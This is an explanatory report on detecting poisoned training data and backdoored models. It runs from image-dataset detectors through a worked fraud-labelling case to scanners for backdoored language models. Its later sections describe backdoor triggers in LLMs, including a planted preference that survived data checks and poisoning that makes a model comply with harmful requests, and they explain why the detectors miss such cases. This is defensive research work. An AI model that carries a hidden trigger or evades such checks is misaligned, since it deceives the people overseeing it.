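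*ACT as Human* (2025) tested models that check labels on images and other data, and found that false alarms made up about 5% to 15% of the whole dataset. On one set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms, compared with 4,866 for the same number of random guesses. Someone would still have to review those 2,805 correctly labelled images. How serious this is depends on how rare the altered records are.

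Developers can reduce false alarms by telling the model that checks the records to be cautious. In *AutoData* (2026), the researchers asked a Gemini model to list only the factual errors it was confident about in training documents, and told it that a false alarm was worse than a miss. They also told it to ignore vague generalisations and bad reasoning from correct facts. These instructions are sensible for general cleaning but less suitable for finding deliberate changes, where a miss may be more harmful than a false alarm.

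A reviewer model can miss much less poisoned text if it reasons before it answers. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a model that answered immediately missed almost 86% of one kind of poisoned text. When it reasoned step by step first, it missed 3.75%, though it also rejected slightly more good text. Some of the models in these studies are old, and current ones would probably do better on general knowledge questions. But even a very capable model cannot tell from an amount and a merchant code whether a cardholder approved a payment.

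A reviewing model is also not fully independent of the text it reviews. If it was trained on the same websites, it may have learned the same false claim and so may not flag it.

Some poisoned data contains no false statements for a fact check to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted preference survived eleven data-level checks, including review by a model told what to look for.

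### Expert review

The most expensive check is to have a specialist investigate each record. An investigator might read a payment's case file and call the cardholder, or a radiologist might reread a medical scan alongside the patient's later results. Careful verification can't be rushed, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that its cost grows with every record.

Looking at a record is much less reliable than investigating it. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images and altered 100 images in each set, using a different poisoning method for each set. Three annotators inspected each set, viewing every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

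The annotators caught 91.67% of the altered images when only the labels had changed, and an average of 89.2% when both the image and the label had changed. When the image had changed but the label still looked correct, they caught less than 14%. This was barely better than chance, since they also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, and flagging a tenth of all images at random would catch 10% of the altered ones.

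One would expect this result from clean-label poisoning. The study used only one collection of images, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing whether higher resolution would help. The annotators also had nothing to compare the images with, so we can infer little from the result about specialists who have access to outside evidence.

If a reviewer recognises only a share *d* of altered records, the firm has to replace *q* with *q* × *d* in the sampling calculation. At the annotators' rate for changed labels, the 15,000 checks become about 16,300. At 14%, roughly their rate for changed images, the firm would need about 107,000. In that case, the firm would spend its money better by giving fewer people the original source of each record than by hiring more people to look at the same screen.

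Language models can help decide which records the experts see. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined parts of two datasets that researchers use to test the translation of English into formal logic. About 42% of the items in each contained annotation errors, and correcting them raised the scores of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. In the same study, a language model directed human reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong, which substantially reduced the reviewers' work without making the corrections worse. To catch deliberate changes, the firm should also send the experts some randomly chosen records, since the model may miss a well-made alteration.

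Experts also disagree with one another. The clinicians who rated answers for Zhou and colleagues had a kappa of 0.64, which indicates substantial but far from complete agreement. Two specialists should therefore check each important record separately and write down their evidence. The records that pass can form a verified set, which some automatic detectors need as a starting point. The set's purity matters more than its size, because Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such detector useless.

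## Finding altered records through a model's representations

A trained model can help an expert who investigates records one at a time decide where to start. A neural network classifies an image or a payment by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Two records that look alike to a person can have quite different representations, and several detection methods compare representations to find altered records.

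### Why altered records can stand out inside a model

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, experimented on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They added a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, to images from one class and gave them the label of another. They found the altered images by searching the model's representations. The mark predicts the false label very well, so training gives it a large effect on the representation, which moves the altered images away from the ordinary ones. Searching the pixels did not work, because two ordinary photographs of birds differ by far more than a few pixels.

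In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compared sorting raw images with sorting a model's representations of them, using handwritten digits with 10% of each class altered. They found the altered images with an F1 of only 15.8% when they sorted the raw images into two groups, compared with nearly 100% when they sorted the representations.

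They suggest this happens because an altered image still resembles its original class. A 9 with a mark in the corner and the label "0" still has the strokes of a 9. The model has to tell 9s from 0s to classify ordinary digits, so it encodes the altered image partly as a 9. It doesn't need to learn how ordinary 0s differ from one another, so its encodings of them end up closer together.

### Activation clustering

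In the method Chen and colleagues built on this idea, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data. The defender then runs every training record through the model and saves the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces, just before the final answer. Taking one label at a time, the software compresses each list to about ten numbers and divides the records into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. K-means places two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

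K-means always produces two clusters, even when nobody has altered anything, so the defender has to judge whether the split indicates tampering. A quick check is to compare the clusters' sizes. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, unaltered classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while altered records nearly always formed a smaller cluster of their own. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 correctly sorted most classes into altered and unaltered, but two altered classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

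The most reliable test was also the slowest. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new model without it and uses that model to classify the removed records. Let *l* be the number of records that get their stored label and *p* the number that get the most common other label. A ratio *l*/*p* below 1 is suspicious. Altered clusters scored at most 0.13, and clean ones scored at least 3.5. The gap is large, but the triggers were conspicuous and the altered records made up 10% to 33% of the class.

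### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the direction in which the representations of one label vary most. If a small group lies far from the rest, that direction tends to point towards it. The software takes all the records with one label, subtracts their mean representation *r̄* from each representation *r*ᵢ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then computes the matrix's top singular vector *v*, which is the direction of greatest spread, and gives each record the score

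*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)².

Suppose five records share a label, and the model encodes each as just two numbers.

| Record | Representation | After subtracting the mean (2, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| D | (1, 5) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| E | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares of the centred first coordinates add up to 20, those of the second add up to 10, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest spread is *v* = (1, 0). Each record's score is then the square of its centred first coordinate. Record E scores 16 and the others each score 1, although E's second coordinate is average.

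The defender estimates the most altered records that any label could contain, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring records from every label, and retrains the model. In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 500 altered images to a class of 5,000, and at most seven remained after the removal. The retrained models gave the attacker's label to marked images about as rarely as models trained on clean data did. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the ordinary images more varied.

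They also proved a condition under which the method is sure to work. If a share ε of the label's records is altered, and the variance of each group is at most σ² in every direction, it is enough that

‖μ_clean − μ_altered‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the two μ are the mean representations of the clean and altered records. At 10%, the means must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, and Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. Still, the formula shows that rarer alterations have to be more extreme to stand out.

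### How later tests rate the two methods

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on backdoors triggered by a small square. On chest X-rays, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the altered images whether they made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset. The spectral method was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.99 when 1% of the images were altered and 0.89 when 10% were.

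On CIFAR-10, the methods did fairly well when 1% or 5% of the training images were altered, but failed at 10%. Clustering then found none of the 5,000 altered images and the spectral method's AUROC was 0.545, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of targeted inputs. The attack had moved all 5,000 images into one class that already held 5,000 ordinary ones. To limit false alarms, Tamang's software flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The altered images made up a third of the class at the 5% level, but half of it at 10%. The spectral method probably failed for a similar reason. When half of a class is altered, the mean lies midway between the altered and ordinary images, so both groups are equally far from it.

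A defender could have caught this attack by counting labels, since one class had doubled in size. False alarms are a more common problem. On clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged no images in three of five training runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. Tamang has not yet explained the difference.

These tests all involved a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied an alteration without one, which is closer to the payments case. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with code. The altered records kept their descriptions, but insecure code that did the same job replaced the secure original. Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures could isolate the altered records in any of three models. This result makes sense given how the methods work, because the altered records had no shared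 mark for training to amplify.

### Comparing a record with its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check compares each record's label with the labels of the *k* records that have the most similar representations. It flags the record if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours.

This check can expose clean-label poisoning. An altered picture of a frog may look like a frog to a person and carry the correct label, while the model encodes it much like an aeroplane. Its neighbours are then mostly labelled "aeroplane", which doesn't match its own label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that the check found virtually all the altered images from two attacks of this kind if *k* was well chosen.

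The check did worse in more recent tests by Han and colleagues, who ran it against three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each at three strengths, with 500 altered images every time. On average it found between 19 and 219 of the altered images, and between 46% and 91% of the images it removed were clean. It still cut the attack success rate from as much as 100% to between 0% and 20%. Some of these attacks apparently need most of their altered images to work, so a detector can be useful even if it misses many of them.

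### SAGE

The three methods above work without any confirmed altered records. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for a defender who has already investigated some records and confirmed that a few are altered. Those few show what the attack looks like, whereas a detector that relies on clean examples has only normal data to compare against and must treat anything unusual as suspect.

SAGE gets its representations from a separate network, which Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a different collection of images with 100 classes. During training, the software predicts each image's class from the classes of similar images, and adjusts the network until images of the same class have similar representations. The suspect data is not used in this training, so it cannot distort the representations.

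To judge a record *i*, the software compares it with every record *j* in the verified set:

*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)).

Here *z* is a representation and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The scale τ controls how much more the closest matches count than the rest, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean record. The result is a weighted share of poisons, and SAGE removes the record if that share is at least 0.5.

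The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. This example uses a τ of 13, roughly the value learned in training in one of the tests. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.7 to two of the clean images and 0.2 to the other 18 would score about 0.93, so SAGE would remove it. If its similarity were 0.7 to both poisons and 0.9 to those two clean images, it would score about 0.07 and SAGE would keep it.

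Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger, and four planted backdoors. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with ranges where they varied the strength of the alteration. The earlier method in the table is the nearest-neighbour check for the attacks without a trigger and activation clustering for the backdoors.

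| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Earlier method | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | No | 15–35% | 0–10% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | No | 95–100% | 0–20% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | No | 75–100% | 5–10% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | Yes | 91% | 4% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | Yes | 90% | 89% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | Yes | 94% | 94% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | Yes | 94% | 94% | 34% |

In every setting without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. Against one version of Gradient Matching, SAGE and EPIC, another defence in the study, both cut the attack success rate to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000. SAGE reduced ordinary accuracy by between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200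 classes, it found only about half of the poisons, but this was enough to cut the success rate of the one attack tested from 30% to 10%.

The backdoor results are weaker. After SAGE cleaned the data, the most resistant backdoor still worked on 46% of targeted inputs, which is too high to be acceptable. FLARE, a competing method, cut the success rate of each of the four backdoors to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

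SAGE also depends on someone having already found altered records. If 1% of a dataset is altered, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an investigator would have to check about 470 random records for a 95% chance of finding at least two altered ones. At the payments firm's alteration rate of 0.02%, the investigator would have to check about 24,000. Both figures assume the investigator recognises every altered record they check, but professional annotators usually failed to recognise altered records when the label still looked correct.

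The choice of clean examples also matters. SAGE wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues drew the examples at random, compared with about 200 when they drew them evenly from each class. They did not test attackers who design their alterations to avoid SAGE, but they note that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They tested only ordinary images and expect that medical scans or other kinds of data would need separate evaluation.

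### When the clean reference set isn't clean

Many detectors need a set of records that the defender believes to be clean. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, reviewed nine earlier methods for identifying backdoor data. Four needed clean data, and the other five needed a threshold set by hand by the defender. The clean sets can be large. Han and colleagues list methods that need 100 or 1,000 clean records, and one that needs 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

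If 1% of the records are altered and the defender picks 100 at random, the chance of including at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 records, it is nearly certain. Inspecting the chosen records carefully would lower these chances, but not by much if people can't see the alterations.

Zeng and colleagues found that many leading detectors are sensitive to poisoned records mistakenly included in the reference set. In their tests of five methods, poisoning less than 1% of that set made performance collapse, according to Han and colleagues' summary.

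A simplified example shows how a few altered records in the reference set can make a detector miss the rest. Suppose the detector flags any record that isn't close to any record in the reference set. If one altered record gets into the set, every other record with the same alteration is close to it and passes, even if the other 99 records in the set are clean. Real detectors are more complicated, but those that learn what is normal from the reference set can learn to treat the alteration as normal.

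Zeng and colleagues' META-SIFT tries to select a clean set automatically. It relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned records, however the attacker made them. In their tests, it could pick out about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough for most detectors that need such a set.

SAGE reduces the problem because its verified set is small and its poisons are marked correctly. It still needs the records marked as clean to be clean, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when one is not. If inspection missed every altered record, a set of 20 records drawn at random from data with 1% altered would contain at least one poison 18% of the time.

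### A trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the data.

In one example, computer-generated hats were pasted onto training pictures of cats, and the label "cat" was kept. The trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. But every label was correct, and cats sometimes wear hats. A collection with many real photographs of cats in hats would teach a model much the same association without an attacker.

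A model can also have a backdoor when no training records were altered. If a model is trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the model classify the picture as "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this as easily as a planted trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a test of activation clustering on natural backdoors like this. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without natural backdoors overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with backdoors.

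Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible theoretical result in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They showed that the success of a fixed trigger depends on the share of altered data, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data, so the altered records alone are not enough to judge how dangerous a trigger is.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector relies on some assumption, and that a defender should know which one. They do not conclude that detection is hopeless.

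| Method | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The altered records form a separate, smaller cluster within their label | They make up half of the label, or are too few to form a cluster |
| Spectral signatures | The altered records lie far from their label's mean, in the direction of greatest spread | Ordinary records vary more than the altered ones differ from them |
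| Nearest neighbours | Most records near an altered one have a different label | The altered labels are the local majority |
| SAGE | Undiscovered poisons resemble the confirmed ones | The attacker used several unrelated alterations |

Some detection methods assume that altered and clean records are separated in a model's representations. Researchers have shown that an attacker who knows about these methods can make the two kinds of record much harder to tell apart.

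### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, an assumption that is harder for an attacker to break. They reason that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

To make this precise, let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on records with a certain feature when exactly *k* training records have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the stored label to the next best one. The strength of the feature is

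*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or how much one more example changes the model. An effective trigger must be strong at some point, because the model ignores it when no training record contains it and obeys it after training on all the altered ones.

Measuring this takes a great deal of computing. The researchers trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to estimate how much each training image affects a model's output for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, and removed the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often. Each experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search, which their mathematical guarantee does not cover.

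The approach worked well on eight backdoor attacks. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. After cleaning, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation clustering had almost no effect on several of the attacks. An older method, which assumes that altered records do not help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better than the new one on six of the eight attacks but much worse on another.

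The assumption failed in one experiment where the attack altered 5% of the images. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 altered images, and the models learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC was 0.609. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were altered. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to believe. The assumption also fails if the data contains a natural feature stronger than the backdoor, and the method then removes unaltered records.

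*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a source of data was once clean, a reasonably fast test can detect an effective trigger attack on it more often than guessing would. The proof relies on an assumption about the data's history instead of one about the trigger, so it doesn't refute Khaddaj and colleagues. A firm that still has the clean version would do better to compare it with the current data row by row.

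### The 200 relabelled payments again

The payments case is harder than any of the image experiments because the alteration changed the labels but not the inputs. A trained model computes a payment's representation from its details, not its stored label, so two payments with the same details have the same representation even if one of the labels is false.

The narrow pattern contained 150 legitimate payments before anyone changed a label. If many of them were ordinary disputes, in which a customer had forgotten a purchase and an investigator rightly closed the case as legitimate, the 200 relabelled frauds would look just like them and have the same label. The model's representations would then not separate the two groups.

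Another difficulty with the spectral method is that the relabelled payments make up only 0.02% of the 980,200 records labelled "legitimate". By the formula above, their mean would have to be about 171σ from the mean of the other records to guarantee detection. Even within the merchant category, it would have to be about 34σ away.

Activation clustering is unlikely to isolate so few records either, but suppose it put the pattern's 350 payments labeled "legitimate" in their own cluster. A new model trained without them would learn from only the 50 remaining fraud labels in that pattern, so it would classify all 350 as fraud. The ratio *l*/*p* would be 0, well inside the suspicious range. The original data would give the same result, because removing the 150 honest payments would leave 250 frauds, and the new model would classify all 150 as fraud. The test therefore flags both the altered store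 and the true one, which is the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

Their own method probably wouldn't help, because the altered pattern is not an unusually strong feature in the simple model used earlier. Adding one more payment labelled "legitimate" changes the pattern's fraud score no more than it would change the score of any honest pattern of 400 payments with the same mix of labels.

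A nearest-neighbour check would do harm for the same reason as confident learning. Most payments in the pattern are now labelled "legitimate", so the check would flag the 50 frauds that still have the correct label. If the firm blocks payments that score above 50%, any successful attack would cause this problem. The attack succeeds only if fewer than half of the payments in the pattern are still labelled "fraud", which means most neighbours have the false label.

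A comparison with confirmed cases, as in SAGE, is more promising. Suppose the firm investigates a few labels that don't match the chargeback ledger and confirms that they are false. Searching the store for similar payments would then lead it to the rest of the pattern. The method would first need testing on payment data, and the firm shouldn't follow SAGE in deleting what it finds. The 400 payments look alike, so the search would return all of them. If the firm deleted them, the retrained model would have to rely on the rest of the merchant category, where the fraud rate is about 4.4%, and it would let the fraudulent payments through, as the attacker wanted.

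The firm should use the result as a list of records to investigate. At ten minutes each, checking the 350 payments labelled "legitimate" would take about 58 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for a random search of the whole store. Correcting the 200 false labels would return the pattern's fraud rate to 62.5%, and the retrained model would again block payments that match the pattern.

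## Testing the decisions the model has learned

The relabelled payments may look the same as legitimate ones inside the model. But whoever relabelled them wanted to change the model's decisions, and the firm can test those decisions directly.

### Why overall accuracy barely moves

Suppose the firm tests the unaltered model and the altered one on all 1,000,000 payments, using the true labels. The narrow pattern covers 400 of these payments, or 0.04%. The unaltered model blocks all 400, which is correct for 250 of them. The altered model lets all 400 through, which is correct for the other 150. If the two models agree on every other payment, their accuracy differs by 100 decisions in a million, or 0.01 percentage points.

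A smaller test has almost no chance of detecting this. A random sample of 10,000 payments contains about four from the pattern, and for a model that is right 98% of the time, chance alone typically moves measured accuracy by 0.14 points. If the firm scored the models against the stored labels instead of the true ones, the altered model would appear 0.03 points more accurate than the unaltered one.

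The share of fraud that the model catches is a more useful figure. It falls by 1.25 percentage points, because out of 20,000 frauds, the altered model misses 250 that the unaltered one would have stopped. In a sample of 10,000 payments, though, the difference is two or three frauds.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on a small set of held-out applications. This check measures accuracy well but will miss wrong decisions on rare kinds of application.

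### Keeping the test set out of reach

Nobody who can edit the training records should be able to edit the test set. Investigators choose the test payments, establish each label from outside evidence such as the chargeback ledger, and sign the test set like any other dataset. The firm stores it in an account with different administrators. The people who prepare the training data can see the model's results but not the test payments, since an insider who knew what was in the set could choose a pattern the set doesn't cover.

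The test payments must also stay out of the training data, because a model can get a payment right by memorising it. The investigators should choose the payments by group, since a random sample would need about 25,000 payments to include ten from the narrow pattern. They have to keep adding recent cases, because criminals change their methods.

### Writing down the decisions that must hold

Before anyone trains the new model, the investigators should list the decisions it has to get right. For example, it might have to block payments that fit the narrow pattern, which the firm knows are mostly fraudulent because it has confirmed 250 cases. It might also have to catch a minimum share of verified fraud in each merchant category. If a new model fails any of these requirements, the firm doesn't release it until someone has explained the failure.

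The list has to be written before anyone sees the results, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for example, researchers wanted to test a detection method on 13 language models that others had trained to have a hidden behaviour. They first registered two criteria for having it. A model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an unaltered model after allowing for chance. Only seven of the 13 models met both criteria.

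For groups that nobody has listed, the firm can compare the model's scores with verified outcomes. The altered model gives payments in the pattern a 12.5% chance of fraud, so ten of them should include one or two frauds. The true rate is 62.5%, so investigators who check ten will typically find six. They will find at least five in 87% of such tests, compared with fewer than one in 200 if the model's score were right.

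Ten payments are therefore enough to test one group, but the firm can't test every group this way. With 2,500 groups of 400 payments, it would have to investigate 25,000 payments, which would take over 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. At a rate of one in 200, it would also get about a dozen false alarms. The firm should test the groups where it has most to lose, and any group in which the model's decisions have recently changed.

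### Changing one fact at a time

A one-change test alters a single detail of an input and checks whether the decision responds as it should. Suppose a payment fits the narrow pattern in every detail except the merchant code. The tester scores the payment, changes the code to match the pattern, and scores it again. The simple model used throughout gives the following results.

| Payment | Honest model | Altered model |
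|---|---|---|
| Fits the pattern except for the merchant code | 4.4%, lets it through | 4.4%, lets it through |
| The same payment with the matching code | 62.5%, blocks it | 12.5%, lets it through |

An investigator who knows that this combination of details usually means fraud would expect the decision to change, but with the altered model it stays the same. The opposite test changes a detail that should make no difference. If adding a full stop to the merchant's name turns a blocked payment into an accepted one, the model may contain a backdoor or may just be bad.

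These tests take little computing time. A payment with twenty columns and ten possible values in each has 180 variants that differ in one column, and a computer can score them almost instantly. Deciding which responses are proper takes much longer because it requires someone who knows the business. Some variants also describe payments that could never happen, and the model's scores for those aren't very informative.

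### Comparing models trained on successive versions

The firm can find changed decisions without labels by training one model on the approved version of the data and another on the new version, using the same code, settings and random starting numbers for both. It then runs both models on the same million payments and lists every payment on which they disagree.

Some disagreements are harmless, since even a small, legitimate change to the data can tip payments that were close to the threshold. Suppose the firm knows from past retraining that about 1,000 decisions usually change, half of them in each direction. For simplicity, suppose also that these are spread evenly over the store. After the relabelling, the firm would see this:

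| Group | Payments | Usual number of changes | Changes after the relabelling | Of these, from "block" to "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 900 |
| Merchant category | 40,000 | 40 | 440 | 420 |
| Narrow pattern | 400 | 0.4 | 400 | 400 |

The number of changed decisions has risen by 40%, which might justify an inquiry, but the clustering of the extra changes is stronger evidence. About 29% of the changed decisions share a combination of details found in only 0.04% of payments, and all of those decisions changed in the same direction. A program can search the list for such combinations, so nobody has to know the pattern in advance. The firm can then investigate those payments and trace the changed decisions back to the training records that caused them.

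Comparing the two datasets row by row would find the 200 altered labels more directly than comparing the models would. But if the altered labels are mixed with 20,000 genuine corrections, comparing the models shows which of the 20,200 changes affected decisions.

This comparison also helps detect slow changes. If someone alters ten labels a day, the pattern's score falls by 2.5 points a day, from 62.5% to 50% on the fifth day. The firm blocks only payments that score above 50%, so in the simple model all 400 decisions change that day. Real scores vary within the pattern, which would spread the changes over several days. The firm should therefore compare each new model with a fixed, approved one as well as with yesterday's.

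The comparison can't reveal labels that were already false in the first version. A cluster can also have a harmless cause, such as a model learning about a new kind of fraud.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A backdoored model can pass all these tests if none of the inputs contains the trigger, so the defender has to search for inputs that nobody has tried.

For images, the usual approach is trigger inversion. The software looks for one small change that makes a model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures. If *x* is a picture, the changed picture is

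*x*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*,

where *δ* is a pattern, *m* is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and ⊙ multiplies the values pixel by pixel. The software adjusts *m* and *δ* together until the model gives the chosen answer for most pictures, while keeping the mask as small as it can. A very small mask that works on nearly everything is suspicious.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the US government's TrojAI programme, particularly as the tested models grew larger. Searching a model's weights for statistical oddities was faster but worked best on small models. Techniques that did well on images often failed on language, and the paper calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, which have too many possible inputs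 to search.

Language models offer one shortcut because they may repeat their training data. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) starts by giving the suspect model only the special markers that structure a chat. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments and tests how each affects the model. When a phrase is a trigger, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word) concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. The candidates need not be exact because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

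Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

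Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about half the time. If a company scanned 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, such a scanner would catch about nine of the ten and also flag about 50 clean ones.

Whether the shortcut works also depends on what the trigger is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, a simpler procedure than Microsoft's. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked a question about a Harry Potter book, but the question would not have activated the backdoor.

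### A test on 800 backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *ToxScreen*, building roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without those examples. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted version of the model.

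Three methods searched for a trigger by following the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. They never found the planted trigger and instead converged on strings that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons. A much cruder method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, each in turn, to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and trigger by attack success rate.

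The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to try every token, and that would work only if the trigger was a single token. Even the researchers' test requires about 3.6 million responses per model. A vocabulary of only 24,000 tokens has 576 million possible two-token triggers.

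Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models became easier to misuse in general, with or without the trigger. This greater ease of misuse is a useful warning sign and much easier to test for, although it can have other causes.

None of these searches would help the payments firm. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger inversion doesn't apply to poisoning without a trigger. The narrow pattern in the firm's case consists of ordinary payments that customers really make.

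### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the defender has the original model, searching only the changes that fine-tuning made is easier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on the same backdoored models, all fine-tuned from one public 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales, and another made it comply with harmful requests.

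Their best method works on the weights. The software subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one matrix at a time, and splits each difference into separate directions:

*W*_tuned − *W*_original = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ.

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tuned model now pushes its internal state, *v*ᵢ is the internal pattern that triggers the push, and *σ*ᵢ is the strength of the push. The software keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix, estimates how a push in each direction would affect the model's output, and lists the words that would become more likely. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

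In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten words listed. The settings included versions of each backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods rather than as a detector. Someone who didn't know the word would have to read 16 lists for every layer of the model and decide which words suggested a backdoor.

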